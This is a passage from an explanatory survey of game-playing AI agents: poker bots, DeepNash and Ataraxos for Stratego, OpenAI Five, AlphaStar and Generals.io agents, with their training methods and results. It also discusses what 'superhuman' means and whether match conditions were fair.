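Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019), both developed by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, predate these methods. They relied on averaging, and their main tool was counterfactual regret minimisation. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more that player would have earned by always choosing it. Suppose that, after many practice games, the regrets in some situation are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding. The program then calls three quarters of the time, raises one quarter and never folds. It keeps separate regrets for every *information state*, which is everything a player knows when deciding, and weights each result by how likely chance and the opponent were to lead to that state. When two such programs play each other, their average regrets shrink towards zero and their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

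Both agents computed a strategy for a simplified version of poker in advance and improved on it by searching during play. The search must account for every hand a player might hold, because the right action with one hand depends on what the player does with the others. This is feasible in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands. Pluribus faced five opponents at once, so it had no equilibrium guarantee, and the evidence for its strength is purely experimental.

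Stratego is far too large for tables of this kind. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), the paper on DeepNash, reports that even with compression, researchers have applied them only to games with up to about 10¹⁴ information states. Stratego is more than a hundred orders of magnitude larger.

### DeepNash

DeepNash, from DeepMind, learned Stratego through self-play without search and without keeping track of what the opponent's pieces might be. Its learning method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, repeats three steps:

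1. **Change the reward.** The agent loses some reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does. The same amount goes to the opponent, so the game remains zero-sum.
2. **Learn until play settles.** The changed game has a single resting point, and the method provably converges to it.
3. **Move the reference.** The resting point becomes the new reference policy, and the process starts again.

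Perolat and colleagues show how this works in matching pennies, where each player secretly picks heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so at equilibrium both pick heads half the time. The example starts from a reference policy that picks heads 99.9% of the time. At the first resting point, one player picks heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Calculating the next two resting points gives about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%. Each resting point is biased towards its reference, but the references approach the equilibrium.

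The method provably reaches the equilibrium in matching pennies, but in Stratego a neural network can only approximate its three steps. Nobody can measure how close DeepNash came to equilibrium, because that would require finding the best possible opponent. The network also gave every legal move at least a tiny probability, which led to occasional blunders over hundreds of moves. The developers trained it further to drop very unlikely moves and added filters that removed obvious mistakes during play.

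DeepNash played 50 ranked games against strong human players on the online platform Gravon in April 2022 and won 42 of them. This put it third in both that year's ranking and the all-time ranking, which goes back to 2002. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs, none of which it had played in training.

DeepNash learned to bluff without being programmed to. In one game it chased an opponent's 8, a strong piece, with an unrevealed Scout, which is only a 2. The opponent apparently took the Scout for the 10, the strongest piece, and attacked it with the Spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking. The Scout won. In another game, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but many of the opponent's best pieces had been revealed while its own remained hidden. Its value function estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

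DeepNash did not train on human games, but it benefited from human expertise. Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion and a co-author of the paper, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the team used his findings to improve the agent.

### How Ataraxos trains

Ataraxos came three years later, from a mainly academic team. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) first described it in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, and the paper's later version in *Nature* adds other games.

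Two networks learn together from the results of self-play games. The *setup network* creates the starting positions by arranging the 40 pieces one square at a time, so each choice can depend on the pieces already in place. The *move network* chooses a piece and a destination, and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Both networks are small, with 12.6 million and 14.7 million parameters.

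Ataraxos learned without human games, but its developers gave it more help in reading the board than AlphaGo Zero had. The move network's input includes whether each piece has ever threatened, fled from or protected another. It also includes the probability that each hidden piece is of each type, calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random. The developers needed knowledge of Stratego to choose these inputs, although the inputs don't indicate which moves are good.

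The most important part of the method is a schedule. Early in training, when the agent is weak, it takes large steps under strong regularisation. As it improves, both shrink. The move network's reference policy is close to aimless: it picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. In the nth round of training, the weight of the penalty for straying from this policy is

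0.05 / n^0.3

It falls from 0.05 in the first round to about 0.006 in the 1,000th and 0.002 in the 40,000th. The network's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates, drops to a twentieth of its starting value.

The agent did not reach its potential when Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its play lost most of its randomness. It then learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

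The Ataraxos team tried searching during training games, as AlphaZero does, but found that this slowed the games too much to be worthwhile. Stratego has so many possible pairs of setups that playing more games may help more than playing each one better. Ataraxos therefore trains on moves straight from its networks and searches only in real matches. The team also wrote a simulator that can process about 10 million moves a second on one Nvidia H100 chip.

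The team also saved time by training the move network only on moves that turned out much better or much worse than expected, which were at most a quarter of its moves. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. It also made the final agent stronger, for reasons the team doesn't fully understand.

### Search as one more learning update

For its search, Ataraxos needs an idea of what the opponent's hidden pieces are. After the main training run, the developers trained a third network, the *belief network*, to guess them from the course of the game. Suppose Ataraxos has 20 legal moves. It then works as follows:

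1. **Sample the hidden pieces.** The belief network proposes 50 likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. **Play ahead.** The program tries each of the 20 moves in each of the 50 arrangements, which makes 1,000 short games. After the first move, the move network plays both sides for another 39 moves.
3. **Average the results.** The move network evaluates the final positions, and the program averages the values for each of the 20 moves.
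4. **Update the policy.** The program takes the move network's probabilities for the current position and adjusts them with one step of magnetic mirror descent. It then draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

The last step applies the same kind of update as in training to a single position. Values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the network's initial policy and the random reference policy both make two moves equally likely, a lead of 0.05 in average value makes the better move about ten times as likely as the other, while a lead of 0.01 makes it only about 1.6 times as likely. The search can therefore strongly favour a clearly better move while keeping close decisions unpredictable.

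Unlike the poker agents, Ataraxos considers only a few dozen of the possibilities, which is enough because it only has to improve an already good policy. But both the belief network and the short games assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. To prepare the belief network for human opponents, the developers randomly switched off parts of it during training, a standard way to make a network less dependent on familiar patterns. Ataraxos does not adapt its strategy to a particular opponent.

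Ataraxos's setup and move networks trained on 16 H100 chips for a week, and its belief network trained on four of them for four days. That makes about 3,100 chip-hours, not counting the experiments that led up to the final run. Sokota and colleagues put the cost of those chip-hours at a few thousand dollars and estimate that DeepNash's computing would have cost millions at commercial prices. In matches, Ataraxos runs on one chip and takes about 1.3 seconds per move.

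### Ataraxos against people

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took place over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare between them. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

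The team then took Ataraxos to the 2025 Stratego World Championship, where anyone attending could play it. It won 38 games and lost two. These opponents varied in strength, so the result is weaker evidence of the agent's peak level than the series against Niemeijer, but it does show that Ataraxos could handle many different styles of play.

### The same approach in other games

The other three agents in the Ataraxos family play Barrage, Hanabi and dou dizhu. Barrage is a quicker form of Stratego with fewer pieces. Its agent used a smaller move network and searched 10 moves ahead instead of 40, but its setup and move networks still took 12 days to train on four chips.

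Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. With two players, the agents averaged 24.45 out of 25 without search and 24.65 when both used search. Search made a bigger difference with five players, raising the share of perfect games from 27% to 58%. Hanabi involves no bluffing, and a Nash equilibrium does not offer the guarantee it does in zero-sum games, so search is useful beyond the kind of game that motivated it.

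In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, two peasants cooperate against a landlord. Over 10,000 deals, with each program playing both roles, the agent outscored the earlier programs PerfectDou by an average of 0.20 points and DouZero by 0.35. Without search, it still beat them by 0.15 and 0.29, so most of its lead came from training. The results don't show how the agent would do against the best human players.

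### Do these games need special algorithms?

Because simple self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, researchers spent years building learning algorithms based on game theory. One family uses *fictitious play*, in which the agent learns to beat the average of all its past versions. Another uses *double oracle*, in which the agent keeps a collection of past versions and learns to beat the best mixture of them. A third adapts counterfactual regret minimisation to neural networks. Ordinary *policy-gradient* methods, which make actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, appeared in this research mostly as weak baselines.

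Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that nobody had tuned the ordinary methods properly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares seven algorithms on five games. Three are policy-gradient methods: the widely used PPO, its relative PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The other four are the method behind DeepNash and one algorithm from each of the three game-theoretic families.

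The games were a version of liar's dice and four small board games, including a version of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's marks. Each game has about 6 to 27 million information states, which makes it large enough to be a real test but small enough that researchers can compute exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against each policy. Earlier studies had mostly used tiny games or matches between agents. Such matches can mislead when agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

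The team gave each algorithm 50 combinations of settings on every game, then reran the five best with fresh random starts, for about 7,000 training runs. The three policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. DeepNash's method and the one based on fictitious play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. The other two mostly did much worse.

This doesn't mean that naive self-play works, because the policy-gradient methods in the study all had a bonus for keeping their play random, set higher than is usual in single-agent problems. The pull in magnetic mirror descent has much the same effect when the magnet is uniform, and all three methods also limit the size of each update. These games seem to need enough damping, which standard algorithms can provide if the right settings are turned up.

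The study has several limitations. Four of the five games are much alike, and the study tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, although dozens exist. All runs stopped after 10 million steps, and some algorithms might have caught up later. The researchers themselves tuned the methods they expected to lose, and several of them work on Ataraxos, which uses a policy-gradient method. Rudolph and colleagues discuss most of these limitations, published all their runs, and say they have not established that their hypothesis is true. Ataraxos provides further evidence for it at a far larger scale.

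Theory now supports part of this. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach the equilibrium of a regularised game. The proof guarantees that some policy during training gets close, though not necessarily the last one. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) extended the theory. But Ataraxos weakens its regularisation as it trains, and *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on a related method, reports that no proof is known that magnetic mirror descent converges under these conditions.

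## How agents learn long real-time video games

In a typical Dota 2 match, OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions, one every 0.13 seconds for 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with about 80 moves in a game of chess and about 150 in Go. With so many decisions, it is even harder than in Stratego to tell which ones determined the result.

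At each step, OpenAI Five chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, has about 10²⁶ possible actions, because each one specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. Both agents see only part of the map at a time, so they need to remember what they saw earlier.

Getting started may be the hardest part. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical trap, in which an agent has learned to fight with ground units but might do better with aircraft. Aircraft only help once the agent has put up the right buildings and learned to handle them well. Clumsy attempts lose games, so training pushes the agent back to ground units. It would have to get thousands of steps right by chance to discover the advantage of aircraft.

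The agents in this section choose actions directly from their networks' output, without searching ahead during play. They therefore have to learn any long-term planning in training.

### OpenAI Five's training

OpenAI Five began training from random parameters in June 2018. Five copies of one network control the team's five heroes, and each copy keeps its own memory of the match. The network has about 159 million parameters. It receives about 16,000 values describing roughly what a human player could find out, rather than the image on the screen. In 80% of training games, the agent played against its latest version. In the rest, it played against past versions, favoring those it did not reliably beat, so that it would not forget how to handle them.

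The learning method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard policy-gradient method that did well in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. After a stretch of play, the program compares what followed each action with what the value function had predicted. The difference is the action's *advantage*, A. In its simplest form, it is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values before and after the action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

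A single result can be luck, so PPO also limits how far one update can go. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, training tries to raise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 10% and an advantage of 0.5. Raising its probability to 12% gives a score of 0.6. Raising it to 15% also gives 0.6, so going past 12% doesn't increase the score. The agent then keeps playing with the new policy, and the process repeats.

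This method needs an enormous supply of new games. Berner and colleagues found that training on the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that data only a few minutes old was noticeably worse. At its largest, the system used 1,536 graphics chips to update the network, nearly as many to choose actions, and over 170,000 processors to run the game. In mid-2018 the agent was playing about 180 years' worth of Dota 2 a day. Judging by the number and size of its updates, the total was tens of thousands of years over the whole run, which took 180 days of training spread over ten months. The updates alone used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.

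OpenAI had expected a game like this to require new algorithmic ideas, and was surprised to find that the main thing missing was scale. The original run used more computation than the final design needed, because the developers changed the system throughout training. When they later trained a second agent from scratch using the final design, training took two months and about a fifth of the computation. The second agent beat the original in over 98% of games.

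### Rewards along the way

In addition to rewarding wins, OpenAI Five's developers used *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent extra rewards for things that usually help it reach the real goal. Each hero gained 5 points for a win, lost 1 for dying, and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold, so 1,000 gold was worth more than winning. Destroying enemy buildings earned points for the whole team. The developers chose these point values at the start, based on their knowledge of the game, and barely changed them afterwards.

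The program subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that what helped one side hurt the other. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that the late game would otherwise have dominated training.

The remaining adjustment, *team spirit*, set how much teammates shared their rewards. If a hero earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

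rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0, it keeps all 10. With τ = 0.3, it gets 7.6 and each teammate gets 0.6. With τ = 1, all five get 2. Only full sharing matches the real aim, since a team wins or loses together, but it also rewards heroes for things they had no part in. The developers started at 0.3, so that each hero could first learn to fight, and ended at 1.

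Berner and colleagues also lengthened the agent's *horizon*, a measure of how far ahead it takes rewards into account, from 1 minute to 14 over the training run. The horizon is the length of one step, 0.13 seconds, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. In a separate test, they continued training an agent that had a 3-minute horizon, using longer horizons. It improved with every increase, up to horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, though by less each time.

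In a small experiment without reward shaping, an agent rewarded only for the final result still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on a rating scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 105, and the agent that beat the world champions 254. It learned much more slowly than an agent with shaped rewards, and nobody trained it long enough to see where it would stop improving.

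The drawback of shaping is that the agent learns to collect points, which are only a rough proxy for winning. While looking into a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. Berner and colleagues believe that training had not produced this improvement because it hardly changed the number of points the agent collected.

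### From defeat in 2018 to the world champions

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2 with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without a few items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules controlled which items it bought, which abilities it improved and how it used the courier that delivers purchases. In a short experiment, training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%, but this is weak evidence of how much the extra heroes would slow learning at the much higher level the agent reached later.

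In August 2018, the agent lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, the sport's biggest tournament, one to paiN Gaming and one to a team of Chinese veterans. Its losses to professionals lasted between 39 and 53 minutes. The agent then favoured large early fights, which could win a match in under 20 minutes but left it unable to recover if it fell behind.

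The developers then doubled the size of the network's memory and kept training. The agent learned to gather resources when it was losing, and it won all ten of its games against three professional teams between October and February. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes.

Two games are too few to show how an agent copes with unfamiliar tactics, so OpenAI let the public play against its agent for four days in an event called Arena. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. That total includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play began. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, some more than once.

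### AlphaStar and its league

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people by predicting players' actions from a public collection of StarCraft II replays. This alone put it above 84% of ranked players. DeepMind (2019) reported that an earlier agent trained in the same way beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. After imitation learning, AlphaStar trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning.

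StarCraft II strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so plain self-play can make an agent forget what it has learned. For example, an early attack may beat a player who invests everything in the economy, heavy defence may beat the early attack, and investing may beat heavy defence. Once the agent and its copies stop using early attacks, defences use up resources without helping, so training gradually removes them. An older version of the agent can then beat it with an early attack.

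Vinyals and colleagues measured this forgetting by pitting agents against all their past versions and recording the lowest win rate. With plain self-play, it averaged 46%. It rose to 71% when the agent played half its games against past versions, favouring those it found hardest to beat. Overall strength hardly differed, with Elo ratings of 1,519 and 1,540. An agent can therefore seem almost as strong as another overall and still lose to one of its own past versions more often than not.

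The full training system, the *league*, also contained agents whose only job was to find weaknesses:

- **Main agents**, one for each of the game's three playable races, trained against each other and against past members of the league. These were the agents DeepMind wanted to end up with.
- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, played only against the current main agents. A main exploiter could use a trick that would fail against anyone else, as long as it beat its target.
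- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

The program periodically added a frozen copy of each agent to the league, nearly 900 in all. It also returned exploiters to their human-like starting point so they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining attacks on old ones. In a smaller test, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters still missed some weaknesses, and *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters were much better at finding them when they had specific goals.

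The league's 12 agents each used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. Few other groups could match this computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source agent that started from AlphaStar's method, could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on StarCraft II's official online ladder, with limits on how fast it could act. The final agents won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of players, at Grandmaster level with all three races. AlphaStar played the full game, unlike OpenAI Five, but ranking in the top 0.2% is a weaker result than OpenAI Five's win over the world champions.

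### How much AlphaStar needed human games

Human data stayed in use after the imitation stage. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar paid a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained network. In some games it also received a strategy from a human replay, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and earned a reward for following it. Vinyals and colleagues tested these ingredients on one map, with one race on both sides:

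| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent barely learned to play, since a program that never acts is rated 0 on this scale and the game's easiest built-in opponent is rated 418.

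More surprisingly, the middle rows show that ordinary reinforcement learning from a human-like starting point gained only 84 points over imitation alone, while the penalty added another 380. The replays seem to have helped most by keeping the agent's experiments close to sensible strategies throughout training.

StarCraft II may still be possible to learn from scratch. The test runs stopped after ten billion steps, while OpenAI Five trained on roughly ten trillion, judging by the number and size of its updates. Steps in the two games are not equivalent, but the difference is a thousandfold, so an agent that learns slowly at first might have improved with more training. The agent without human data also had no shaped reward to guide it.

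### The Generals.io agent

In the browser game *Generals.io*, two players each start with one base, called the "general", on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. They build armies, spread across the map and try to capture each other's general. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory, and both move at the same time, every half second.

Matej Straka of Charles University in Prague built two agents for Generals.io, and the first relied on people in much the same ways as its predecessors. An agent that moves at random on a full-size map almost never captures the enemy general, so it has almost no wins to learn from (Straka 2026, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*). Straka therefore started with *behaviour cloning*, training the agent to imitate human moves from 16,320 games between strong players. This produced an agent in the top 150 on the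 public ladder.

Plain self-play took the agent into the top 100, but it attacked constantly and lost to people who defended well. Straka then added a pool of past versions as opponents and a shaped reward. Each position has a *potential*, φ, which is high when the agent has more land and troops than its opponent, and every move adds φ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole game, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the final potential minus the starting one. If the final potential is always set to zero, the total bonus is the same whatever the agent does. The bonus can therefore speed up learning, but it can't make a losing strategy better than a winning one. OpenAI Five's rewards didn't guarantee this. With the opponent pool and the shaped reward, Straka's agent reached the top 25, though it won only about 10% of games against the very best players.

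The second agent used none of the three kinds of help. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that started from random settings, played only against its current self and received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It trained with PPO for seven days on four H200 chips and played about 40 billion game turns, which would take more than 600 years at the speed of the online game.

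A new simulator made this possible. It runs about 78 times as fast as the old one on the same processors. It can also run on a graphics chip, where it simulates over 40 million turns a second, about 4,900 times the old simulator's best speed.

The developers still gave the agent some help. At first, the generals started only two to six squares apart, so that even random moves sometimes captured one. The program moved them farther apart as the agent improved. The developers also chose which information the agent kept, such as where it last saw enemy troops, instead of leaving the network to learn what to remember.

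Two techniques from Ataraxos also helped. Training only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, let the program make roughly twice as many updates in the same time. For matches, the team used a running average of roughly the last thousand versions of the network. At the end of training, this average was about 32 Elo points stronger than the latest version. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average may preserve skills against opponents that the agent no longer meets in self-play. If so, averaging provides a little of the benefit of a league with almost no extra computation.

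The agent played on the public ladder from April to June 2026 and came first in all ten weekly standings, winning 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32–18. These two scores include some later games. The score against Mithraaaa is strong evidence that the agent was the better player. The score against shimatetsu is weaker evidence, since an equally skilled player would do at least that well over 50 games about 3% of the time. Straka writes that other people have since built on the published code and the agent has slipped to second place.

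### Why the need for human help shrank

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated human games? | No | Yes | No |
| Rewards besides winning | Points for gold, kills, buildings and more | Rewards for following human strategies | None |
| Opponents in training | Current and past versions | A league | Current version |
| Other human help | Scripted purchases, 17 heroes only | Penalty for straying from human play | Easier starting positions, chosen memory features |
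| Decisions per game | About 20,000 | Thousands | About 730 |
| Chips for learning | Up to 1,536, for 180 days | 384, for 44 days | 4, for 7 days |

Better algorithms account for only part of the change. OpenAI Five and both Generals.io agents learned with PPO, and the techniques borrowed from Ataraxos brought moderate gains.

The two Generals.io agents make the best comparison because they played the same game. The first learned from about 143 million samples of play, and the second collected about 80 billion. Straka concludes that imitation and shaping had been ways of coping with too little experience. The second agent also had a better network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience. However, a newer controlled test on a smaller map also suggests that shaping matters less as experience grows. After 5,000 rounds of training, agents with shaped rewards led agents without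 them by about 149 Elo points. After 10,000 rounds, the lead had fallen to 93 points, and in two of four pairs it had disappeared. The test doesn't support Straka's claim that shaping is harmful in the long run.

Generals.io is also an easier game, and this advantage is hard to separate from its faster simulator, because the game has so few rules that a graphics chip can run hundreds of thousands of games at once. Dota 2's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and OpenAI had to run the original game on ordinary processors at about half its normal speed. A random player can also win Generals.io by accident if the bases are close together, but no similarly small change to StarCraft II would let a random player discover how to build and use an air force. Beating the best human also takes less skill in Generals.io, because its best players come from a community of thousands, while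 Dota 2 has full-time professionals who compete for millions of dollars.

OpenAI Five learned a very complex game without imitation in the same year that AlphaStar relied on it, which complicates any account of steady progress away from human help. The difference lies partly in how each system received that help. Random play is unlikely to discover a long-term plan for what to buy and in what order. OpenAI's developers wrote this plan as fixed rules, while AlphaStar learned its build orders from human replays. Generals.io has no comparable list of purchases to learn, so its agent could do without either kind of help. These three projects did not test whether enough experience could also replace human examples in StarCraft II.

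## What counts as superhuman and how large the margin is

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a reduced version of Dota 2. AlphaStar played all of StarCraft II but fell short of the best players. Whether either agent was superhuman depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least four claims:

1. The agent has beaten a professional.
2. It beats the best human players over a long series.
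3. It beats every human, including people who have studied it and looked for weaknesses.
4. It plays perfectly, so that no opponent of any kind could do better.

The most useful meaning of "superhuman" is that an agent can reliably beat the best human players under stated conditions. Beating a professional is the weakest claim, because professionals differ so much in strength. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five months before it played Lee Sedol, and Fortune (2016) noted that Lee was still a much more formidable opponent.

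An agent can be superhuman in this sense and still lose to someone who studies it. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* reports that an American amateur beat the Go program KataGo in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program, on the other hand, is not superhuman, because a careful adult also plays perfectly and never loses to it.

| Agent | Beat a professional? | Beat the best humans? | Beat people who could study it? |
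|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes, Lee Sedol 4–1 and later Ke Jie 3–0 | Hardly tested |
| AlphaStar | Yes | No, it ranked above 99.8% of players | Not tested, because it played anonymously |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | Yes, OG 2–0, with 17 heroes | No, 29 teams beat it within four days |
| Ataraxos | Stratego has no full-time professionals | Yes, Pim Niemeijer 15–1 with 4 draws | Partly, because Niemeijer had three weeks |

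None of the four is known to play perfectly, and some of the match results are weaker evidence than they look. If two players are equally good, each has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, so AlphaGo's 4–1 win against Lee could have been luck. Likewise, OpenAI Five would have had a 25% chance of beating an equally good OG 2–0. The stronger evidence for AlphaGo is that its successor, Master, won 60 fast online games in a row against top professionals. Ataraxos won 15 of its 16 decisive games against Niemeijer, which an equal player would do less than once in 3,000 attempts.

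### From scores to ratings

The Elo scale turns a score into a gap between two players. If one player is rated D points above the other, that player's predicted average score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. To get the gap from a score, the formula becomes

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games and drew 4, a score of 85% with draws counted as half a win. That corresponds to a gap of about 300 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(0.85/0.15)). Because 20 games is a small sample, the score Ataraxos would average in a very long series could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 97%, a gap of about 170 to 600 points.

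The Elo formula gives no finite rating gap for a clean sweep, such as AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over an earlier AlphaGo, so researchers rate such agents through chains of closer matches. This method gave AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, about 1,400 points above the best professionals. If that gap is accurate, a top professional would win about one game in 3,000. No professional played AlphaGo Zero in public, so the figure depends on programs' results against each other and on the assumption that rating gaps can be added along the chain.

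Ratings are even harder to interpret in games with a lot of randomness. Suppose a coin toss decides half the games, and the better player always wins the rest. Even a perfect player would score only 75% against a beginner, which corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points. Stratego is less extreme, but a good player can still lose by attacking the wrong hidden piece. A 300-point gap in Stratego may therefore reflect a larger difference in skill than a 300-point gap in chess.

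Randomised strategies cause a separate problem for ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy averages 50% against everybody, so a perfect player would get the same rating as an average one. A player who is good at exploiting weak opponents could be rated higher but lose nearly every round to someone who worked out their pattern. The rating measures results against the players in the pool, so it can't show how close a player is to being unbeatable.

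Poker researchers usually report winnings per hand. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands from four professional opponents over 120,000 hands, where the big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets. This measures the size of its advantage directly, but only against those four opponents.

### Were the conditions fair?

An agent may win a video game by acting faster or seeing more than its opponent, rather than by making better decisions. AlphaStar's first matches, which DeepMind made public in January 2019, led to the best-known dispute over this. The agent beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. It read information about all visible units directly from the game, while its opponents had to move a camera around the map.

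DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Many players found the average misleading. A human's count includes many redundant clicks, while AlphaStar's actions were precise and came in bursts of over 1,000 a minute during battles, when speed matters most. DeepMind's researchers replied that they had taken their speed limits from human data. But one of those limits, an average of 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, let the agent take most of its 50 allowed actions in a single second.

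DeepMind maintained that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed or its view of the map. The company trained another version that had to move a camera, and reported that it was nearly as strong in internal tests. Komincz beat that version in a live game, but one game is too little evidence to decide whether DeepMind was right, especially as the new version had trained for only a week.

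The agent that later reached Grandmaster level viewed the game through the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, though the game's own counter could record one of these as up to three. Wünsch helped set the limits and approved them. Vinyals and colleagues found that a stricter limit on actions made the agent much weaker, while a looser one did not make it stronger, perhaps because it then spent its training refining fast manoeuvres instead of learning more strategies. The agent earned its 99.8% ranking under these fairer conditions, so the ranking is more informative than the 10–0 score.

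OpenAI Five raised similar objections. It originally reacted in 80 milliseconds, much faster than a person can. OpenAI slowed it to 200 milliseconds before its public matches in the summer of 2018 and saw no change in its play, which OpenAI attributed to the agent's strength being teamwork rather than reflexes. The agent also received, all at once, the exact position, health and items of everything its team could see, while human players had to look for this information. OpenAI replied that learning from screen images would have required thousands more graphics chips, but the agent still had an advantage in fights where a player must judge a distance in a fraction of a second.

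The restricted rules probably mattered more. Two teams of five can choose about 4.9 million different line-ups from 17 heroes, and about 22 quadrillion from all 117. Much of a professional's knowledge is about heroes and combinations that the agent never had to face. OpenAI tried to add more heroes, training with up to 25 for several weeks, but by the time of the match against OG the agent played the new ones only about as well as the top 5% of players. The result of that match is evidence that OpenAI Five was superhuman at the reduced game, but it is little evidence about the full one.

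Board games avoid the problem of reflexes, but organisers still have to set the thinking time and hardware. There is no standard way to equate an hour of human thought with a second on a graphics chip. Ataraxos used one chip and about 1.3 seconds a move, so extra thinking time is very unlikely to explain its win over Niemeijer. The organisers of a 2026 Go match set the conditions to help the human.

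### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, in a match marking ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In a preview of the match, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026), Shin said that beating AI on even terms was now impossible. He thought he would be the favourite with a three-stone handicap and that two stones were worth a try.

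With a two-stone handicap, Black starts with two stones on the board and White moves next. Since Black also moves first in an ordinary game, the handicap amounts to one extra move. White usually also gives up the points it gets for moving second. Reported estimates of Black's advantage range from 17 to 18.5 points.

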